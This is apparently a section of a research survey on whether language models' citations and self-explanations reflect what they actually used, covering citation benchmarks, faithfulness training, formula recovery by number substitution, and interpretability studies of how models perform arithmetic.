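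The highest scores on ASQA, 93.7 for documents and 75.1 for quotations, went to a simple baseline that writes the answer first and then searches the documents for similar sentences. Wallat and colleagues call this kind of citation unfaithful by design. If such a method can score highest, a good match with reference evidence is little reason to think that a system cites what it used.

Yeginbergen and colleagues, too, call a quotation faithful if it supports the claim, which they measure by similarity of meaning and by ratings from people and GPT-5.4. On the biomedical questions, 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two of the five documents, a sign that support isn't the only thing that affects what a model cites.

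### Do quotations reveal wrong answers?

A quotation the model didn't use can still help someone check its answer. Elbakian and Carton concede that prompted explanations aren't faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense and ask instead whether bad evidence is a sign of a bad answer. They call this external faithfulness, although it relates evidence to accuracy, like the correlation that Geva and colleagues measured on DROP.

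The models usually returned at least one valid quotation, failing in under 5% of cases on three of the datasets. On long scientific articles, GPT-4 Turbo failed in 40% of cases and Gemini in 25%.

The link between evidence and accuracy was strong on two datasets, SciFact (whether a research abstract supports a claim) and WikiAttack (whether a comment is a personal attack). These are GPT-4's average scores against human-marked evidence:

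| Dataset | Label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Right | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| SciFact | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| WikiAttack | Right | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| WikiAttack | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.18 |

Elbakian and Carton read this as the model finding the right evidence and then adding confounding evidence. The scoring may explain it instead. When a comment isn't an attack, the annotators marked nothing. A model that wrongly calls it an attack will quote something to justify the label, so its precision is 0, while a common convention sets recall to 1 because there is nothing to find. That would produce high recall with very low precision, and wrong labels would almost automatically come with bad evidence. Questions with calculated answers would avoid this problem because there is always a set of numbers to find.

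They also deleted the human-marked evidence and asked the models again. GPT-4's accuracy on SciFact fell from 83%, when it had the full text and quoted before answering, to 63%. But on four of the five datasets, when GPT-4 had failed to quote most of the human-marked evidence, it usually gave the right label even with that evidence deleted. The documents evidently contained other evidence for the answer. Testing whether the model had used its own quotations would require deleting those, as in the erasure tests described earlier.

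### Comparing explanations with internal values

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compares what a model names in a written explanation with what can be found inside the model. One of its tasks uses questions that need two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. Ingmar Bergman directed the film, and he came from Sweden. After the model answers and explains its answer, another language model extracts the connecting name (in this example, the director's) from the explanation. A tool that turns internal values into text then shows whether that name was present while the model was answering.

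The score for an explanation is

F = (number of named concepts that pass the test) / (number of named concepts).

For Gemma-2-27B, the name in the explanation was present in the model's internal values for 69% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 51% and 33%. In one example, the explanation named the linguist Morris Halle, but the internal values indicated Noam Chomsky.

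As with probes, finding a name inside a model doesn't prove that the model used it. The tool also never found the correct connecting name for some of the models' right answers. The models may have gone straight from the film to the country, or the tool may have missed the name.

For a second task, classifying news articles and legal documents, Bhan and colleagues gradually erased a concept from the model's internal values and checked whether the probability of its label fell. On news articles that the models classified correctly, between 55% and 96% of the concepts in an explanation passed this test, depending on the model. The model with the highest percentage was neither the largest nor the smallest.

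F is a kind of precision, since it checks only the concepts that an explanation names. An explanation of the census total that mentioned only Cahul would get a perfect score if Cahul's population affected the answer. For sums, one could also look for partial results. A model that adds the populations of Cahul and Soroca before adding the third town's should represent their total, 50,959, though a model that adds digit by digit might never do so.

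### Training a model to mention what influenced it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, made a causal test part of training. They insert a word or phrase into a question and ask the model for an answer and an explanation. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. Over a whole dataset, faithfulness is the correlation between influence and mention:

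Phi-CCT = Corr(I, M)

Suppose 50 of 100 insertions changed the answer. If the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. If they mention every insertion or none, the correlation is undefined and is counted as 0. A correlation needs many examples, so during training the reward for a single explanation is 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

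The insertions were either random words or hints. In a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, adding the word "secretly" might change the answer from being helpful to taking credit. A hint might be "My teacher believes the answer is A". Before training, the correlations were close to zero. After training, they were 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B on random words, and 0.664 and 0.607 on hints.

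The researchers also trained separate copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. These copies became fairly good at it, but they still didn't mention the influential words in their explanations. So being able to detect an influence and disclosing it are separate skills. (For hints, the paper prints 0.664 and 0.607 for this task as well. Both models matching to three decimal places would be a remarkable coincidence, so one pair may be a copying error.)

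The influence labels came from the models before training. A model's answers can change as it trains, which makes some of the labels out of date. Cheah and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may come from answers drifting towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure. Recalculating the labels at every step would remove this doubt but require more computation.

The skill also transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random words reached only 0.178 on hints, training on hints didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. These results give little reason to assume that a model trained this way would also report which numbers it had added.

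The reward is still closer to the right target than the one in *RSAT*, because it depends on what changed the model's answer.

### Are these tests suited to self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit the explanations that language models write about themselves. They give three reasons. The same model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, so a single run proves little. Models react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the edited content mattered. And models can answer from memory after the relevant words are removed, or refuse because the edited text looks strange.

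Researchers who use the tests have a fairly good answer to the first point. Khan and Bhuyan had their models always choose the most probable token, as did Cheah and colleagues, which largely removes the randomness. Where that isn't possible, researchers can repeat each run and compare how often the answers change.

The comma is harder to explain away. Cheah and colleagues changed one thing at a time and used equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions, so a model could not score well through a fixed habit of mentioning insertions. But if a model is almost evenly split between answers, nearly any inserted word might change which one it gives. The word would then have caused the change, though few people would call it the reason for the answer. Comparing each edit with a harmless one of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from general sensitivity to edits.

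A defender of the tests can say that they are meant to detect answers from memory. If a model cites three populations and gives the same total after someone changes them, the citation didn't show what the model used. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this reading. The objection about strange-looking text mainly concerns deletion, and replacing a number, as suggested earlier, avoids most of it.

The objection about trivial changes is also weaker for numerical answers, because a missing comma is very unlikely to change a total by exactly the amount a test predicts. However, citation swaps in which the number stays the same show that such a test checks the number, not the place the model cites for it.

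Herrewijnen and colleagues also want researchers to ask whether an explanation is actionable, that is, whether it helps people make better decisions. They suggest treating explanations as arguments for a person to check, but insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. For calculated answers, whether the explanation must be faithful depends on the action. A reader who only wants to check a total can add up the cited numbers, however the model reached it, but a developer who wants to repair the model needs the numbers it used.

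## How much of a computation do its input numbers reveal?

A full description of a calculation includes the input numbers the model used, the operation that turns them into the answer, and the internal procedure by which the network produces the result. Extracted spans cover only the input numbers, even when the list is complete and faithful.

Take 26 and 48, one of the annotated pairs from DROP shown earlier. These two numbers fit several kinds of question:

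| The question asks for | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The total | 26 + 48 | 74 |
| The difference | 48 − 26 | 22 |
| The larger number | max(26, 48) | 48 |
| Whether the first is larger | 26 > 48 | No |

Knowing the answer rules out most of the alternative computations, but not always all of them. An answer of 48 could be the larger number or the one that comes second, and for 2 and 4 the difference and the ratio are both 2. The question's wording doesn't establish which computation the model used either, since a model may misread "how many more" as a request for a total.

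A reader who knows which operation a model used still doesn't know how the model performed it. The model could get 74 by adding digits and carrying, by recalling a sum from its training data, or by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately.

### Finding the operation by changing the numbers

To find the operation, one can change the numbers in the passage, record the model's answers and solve for a formula. With two arguments, the simplest candidate is

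answer = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c.

Three runs are enough to solve for the three unknowns. Suppose the model answers 22 for inputs 26 and 48, 21 for 27 and 48, and 23 for 26 and 49. Raising the first input by 1 lowers the answer by 1, so a = −1. Raising the second input by 1 raises the answer by 1, so b = 1. The first run then gives c = 22 + 26 − 48 = 0, and the formula is x₂ − x₁.

Three runs will always produce some formula, even if the operation isn't of this form. A fourth run, with both numbers changed, is therefore essential. The table shows what happens with three different operations:

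| Numbers | Second minus first | Larger number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26, 48 | 22 | 48 | 1,248 |
| 27, 48 | 21 | 48 | 1,296 |
| 26, 49 | 23 | 49 | 1,274 |
| Fitted formula | x₂ − x₁ | x₂ | 48x₁ + 26x₂ − 1,248 |
| Formula's prediction for 60, 50 | −10 | 50 | 2,932 |
| Actual result for 60, 50 | −10 | 60 | 3,000 |

In the first three runs, the second number is larger, so choosing the larger number and copying the second give the same answer. The fourth run distinguishes them because its first number is larger. It would also distinguish x₂ − x₁, which is −10 in that run, from the absolute difference, which is 10.

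The same method can check whether the spans omit a number the model used or include one it didn't. Suppose the model answers the census question by adding the populations of Cahul, Soroca and Orhei, but an extraction head marks only Cahul and Soroca. Varying the two marked numbers gives the formula x₁ + x₂ + 21,065, where the constant is the population of Orhei. If the head had also marked Ungheni, which the model doesn't use, its coefficient would be 0.

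### SoLiS on DROP

Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection of Thought*, automated this approach in a method called SoLiS, short for "solving linear systems". They wanted better answers, not explanations. The language models of the time handled small whole numbers well and large ones badly, so SoLiS finds the formula with small numbers and then applies it to the original ones. For a question that requires 10,477 − 7,459, it might substitute 10 and 7, to which the model answers 3. The steps are:

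1. Change each number in the passage slightly, for example from 98.5 to 98.6, and keep the numbers that affect the model's answer.
2. Replace those numbers with random whole numbers from 1 to 20, keeping their order of size where possible, and record the new answer. Repeat with several sets of numbers.
3. Find a formula that fits the answers.
4. Have a program apply the formula to the original numbers.

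The formulas can include multiplication and division. For example, y = 1 − x₁/x₂ becomes x₂ − x₁ − x₂y = 0 after multiplying by x₂. Once the model has answered, each term's value is known, so only the coefficients are unknown, and the equations are linear in them. Two arguments and the answer can form eight such terms, including a constant.

Zhou and colleagues tried three ways to find the coefficients. One solves the equations exactly. Another searches through all formulas whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1 and whose constant comes from a short list that includes 100. It prefers the formula that matches the most answers exactly or, if too few match, the one with the smallest total error. The last method starts from random coefficients and adjusts them step by step. These are the F1 scores on DROP questions with number answers:

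| Model | Method | Answers above 1,000 | All number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Direct answer | 30.4 | 66.4 |
| BART | Exact solution | 46.4 | 69.3 |
| BART | Search | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| BART | Step-by-step adjustment | 52.8 | 71.7 |
| PoET-SQL | Direct answer | 66.8 | 78.4 |
| PoET-SQL | Search | 76.9 | 81.4 |

BART is a general language model, and PoET-SQL is a version with extra training in numerical reasoning. The search more than doubled BART's score on questions with large answers. So for many questions it got wrong, BART apparently could pick the right numbers and operation but couldn't do the arithmetic.

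Whenever SoLiS corrects an answer, though, its formula gives a different answer from the one the model originally wrote. The formula describes what the model does with numbers like 10 and 7, but the model may have done something else with 10,477 and 7,459. Anyone using the formula to explain an answer should first check that it reproduces that answer, or comes close enough for an arithmetic slip to account for the difference.

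Zhou and colleagues also sorted the formulas that SoLiS found for PoET-SQL by type. Just over half (54.25%) subtracted one number from another, 36.49% involved a constant, as in 100 − x, and 8.92% were additions. The researchers report that the formulas largely fit what the questions asked, but don't count how many did.

### Where substitution fails

SoLiS cannot express a maximum, which Zhou and colleagues illustrate with a question about the length of Donovan McNabb's longest rushing touchdown. Keeping the numbers in the same order of size across runs makes this worse, because the same touchdown is then always the longest and the model appears to copy its length. Copying that length would also give the right answer for the original passage. One could add the maximum to the candidate formulas, but would then have to reverse the order in some runs. Counting questions are harder still, because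 their answers may stay the same whichever numbers are changed.

The model can also make mistakes on the substituted numbers. In the subtraction example, suppose it answers 24 instead of 23 for 26 and 49. That single error of 1 changes the exact solution to 2x₂ − x₁ − 48, which is nonsense. Changing the numbers by larger amounts reduces the effect of such errors. So does using a search that tolerates a few wrong answers, which is probably why the search did best on DROP. Zhou and colleagues also weakened GPT-3 by giving it fewer worked examples. When its accuracy on simple word problems had dropped to 60%, SoLiS still improved it by 5.1 points.

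More arguments require more runs. Zhou and colleagues estimate that five arguments would take at least 50 substitutions per question, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially.

Substitution also assumes that the model treats the altered passage like the original. It might not if the new numbers are implausible, such as a census that gives a town 7 inhabitants or a war that ended in the year 12. Substitutes of realistic size would avoid this problem, but the model would make more arithmetic errors with them.

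### How the arguments reach the answer

Two models can apply the same formula through different internal procedures, so studying the procedure requires examining the models' internal computations. Current language models alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) traces how the numbers in short sums move through GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The researchers used activation patching to copy one component's output from one question to another that differed only in its numbers, then measured how far the prediction moved towards the first question's answer. At the last token of the question, the effect was large for attention in the middle layers and for somewhat later feed-forward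 layers, around layer 20.

Attention and the later feed-forward layers could each have been carrying the arguments or the result. To find out which, the researchers repeated the test with pairs of problems that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying a component between these problems should have almost no effect if it carries the result, but should still have one if it carries the arguments. The later feed-forward layers' share of the total feed-forward effect fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the effect of attention hardly changed. So attention apparently brings the arguments to the last token, where the feed-forward layers turn them into a result. Three other models showed a similar drop.

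Stolfo and colleagues then gave GPT-J questions in which it only had to copy a number, such as how many of one item Paul has when the text gives him two kinds. Here the later feed-forward layers had only 8.7% of the effect. They also compared the 400 most influential neurons in one layer. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words had 50% of these neurons in common, but arithmetic and copying had only 22% or 23% in common, where chance would give about 10%. This is a reason for caution about extraction heads. Picking out a number and calculating with it are both numerical tasks, yet in this model they relied on partly different components. (MSEGenBERT has a different design, so the finding may not carry over.)

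Input numbers can also be hard to detect inside a model that is using them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) studied GPT-NeoX-20B by applying its output layer to its internal values at every stage, to see which token it would predict if it stopped there. In sums such as 306 + 136, the first number became the top prediction at some stage in 49% of cases and the second in 45%. In 64% of cases, only one of the two did. The model is good at such sums, which require information about both numbers, so the other was probably present in a form this method doesn't detect. The correct result typically emerged only around layers 35 to 40 of 44.

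GPT-NeoX-20B answered at most 12% of three-number questions correctly, and GPT-J answered below 10%. Both studies also used numbers small enough to be single tokens. The census question has three five-digit numbers, so these findings provide little evidence about how any model reaches 72,024.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, likewise found that models doing sums without written steps can do the important computation late and only at the last token, after a few middle layers have brought in information from the other tokens. Choosing the operation seems to be a separate step. According to *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025), models that answer word problems directly are better at formulating the calculation than at carrying it out. This fits the SoLiS results, in which BART often had the right formula but the wrong total.

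### Many partial rules

The feed-forward layers don't seem to follow the method children learn at school. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in Llama3-8B and found that many respond to simple patterns. For example, one neuron that is active for 226 − 68 = 158 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to the last digit of the result, or to whether one of the input numbers is even.

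Each rule leaves many candidates, but together they can single out one number. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both. If a third rule favours numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's performance, and the researchers matched 91% of them to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other sums generally fell less. The remaining rules evidently still produced many right answers.

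The researchers chose the types of rule themselves after looking at the neurons' patterns, so they may have missed structure that people don't easily recognize. They also point out that their models read a multi-digit number as one token, and that a model reading single digits might work differently. This caveat may apply to GenBERT, which reads single digits.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a different procedure, in which three mid-sized models represent numbers as positions on a helix (a spiral) and add them by combining those positions, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The digit-by-digit groups of neurons in Llama 3, described earlier, are another account. These may be partial descriptions of the same thing, since a rule about last digits repeats every ten numbers, as a position on a clock face repeats every twelve hours. Researchers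 who can inspect every weight in a model still disagree about how it adds two numbers, so a list of spans isn't enough to settle the question.

Most of this work used bare sums, while DROP's numbers are in prose. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared bare sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those ranked highly in all three. In the later feed-forward layers, these shared neurons were nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction, and performance quickly collapsed without them.

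Naganna and colleagues then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same neurons. But both runs had the same arguments, and in the successful run the later layers already contained the answer, so the copied activity may just have supplied it. If so, the experiment doesn't show what went wrong in the failed run. The cause could be earlier; for example, attention may have brought the wrong number to the last token.

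### A model's description of its own addition

One could also ask the model how it got its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path uses approximate sizes to get a total near 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a total ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model gave the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

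In its explanation, the model named the right arguments and operation and got only the procedure wrong. Tests that change the input and check the answer would not have caught this error, because the procedure it described and the one it used both give 95.

An input number need not be in the text at all. In a list of references, the same model completed the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* as 1995. The features that combine a 6 and a 9 were active here too, and when researchers replaced them with ones for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The 6 came from the volume number, but the 9 came from 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The model had to recall that year, so a perfect extraction head could have marked only the 36.

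*Circuit Tracing* explains that the tracing method works on a replacement model, in which a more readable component approximates the feed-forward layers, so the traced paths may differ from those in the real network. The features themselves don't seem to be an artefact of the replacement, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of addition features in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

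All these models are small or old by current standards. They also added in a single step, whereas newer models can write out their working or run a program.

### Does a model represent which quantities it needs?

Looking inside a model can also help show which arguments it uses. The extraction head in *What's in Your Head?* gave indirect evidence of this. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested it more directly with probes in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The problems describe quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio of a school, and many of them are irrelevant to the question. The model learned to write solutions that compute only the necessary quantities, one step at a time.

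After the model had read a problem and its question, but before it wrote anything, the researchers added the description of one quantity to the input. A probe then predicted from the model's internal values whether the solution needed that quantity. The probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations, the maximum in the training data, and 94.7% of the time on problems with 23.

Ye and colleagues compared the probes with always guessing the more common label, and with the same kind of probe on a model with random weights. The probes on the trained model did much better, which suggests that they weren't simply learning the task themselves. A stricter control would be a model trained to read such problems but not to solve them. If probes on that model did as well, the information would come from understanding the text, not from planning a solution.

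The most interesting evidence comes from the model's mistakes. When the researchers replaced the original question with a different one about the same problem, the model sometimes computed quantities it didn't need. It computed 332 of these in one set of correct solutions, and the probe had labelled 227 of them (68%) as necessary. Over all quantities in the same test, the probe was wrong only 6.6% of the time. If the unneeded quantities had merely been hard to classify, it should have been wrong on about half of them. It seems instead to have detected the model's own mistaken plan.

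But some unneeded quantities may look necessary to any reader, and these could mislead the model and the probe independently. One could check this by training the same model again from a different random start and probing the new copy. If the new probe predicted the first model's unneeded steps as well as the original probe did, the mistakes would come from the problems.

The same models also represented much that they didn't need. Other probes could tell with about 98% to 99% accuracy whether one quantity depended on another, even for quantities irrelevant to the answer. So the models may also represent which quantities are necessary without using that information. Ye and colleagues didn't alter it to see whether the solution changed.

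### What correct spans establish at each level

Correct spans identify the input numbers a correct calculation needs, and the interventions described earlier can test whether the model used them. Even if it did, it may also have used another number from memory.

Correct spans narrow down which operation the model used, and its answer narrows this down further. Establishing the operation requires the model's answers to the same question with several sets of substituted numbers. One set must reverse the numbers' order of size, and another must be held back to test the formula inferred from the rest. The formula should also produce the model's answer to the original question.

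The spans show almost nothing about the procedure the model used. Finding the procedure requires interventions inside that particular model, with numbers of the same length and in the same kind of text. Someone who wants to predict where the model will fail may need to know the procedure, though someone checking a total does not. In Naganna and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in Python code and 65.3% in word problems, although the input numbers and the operation were the same.
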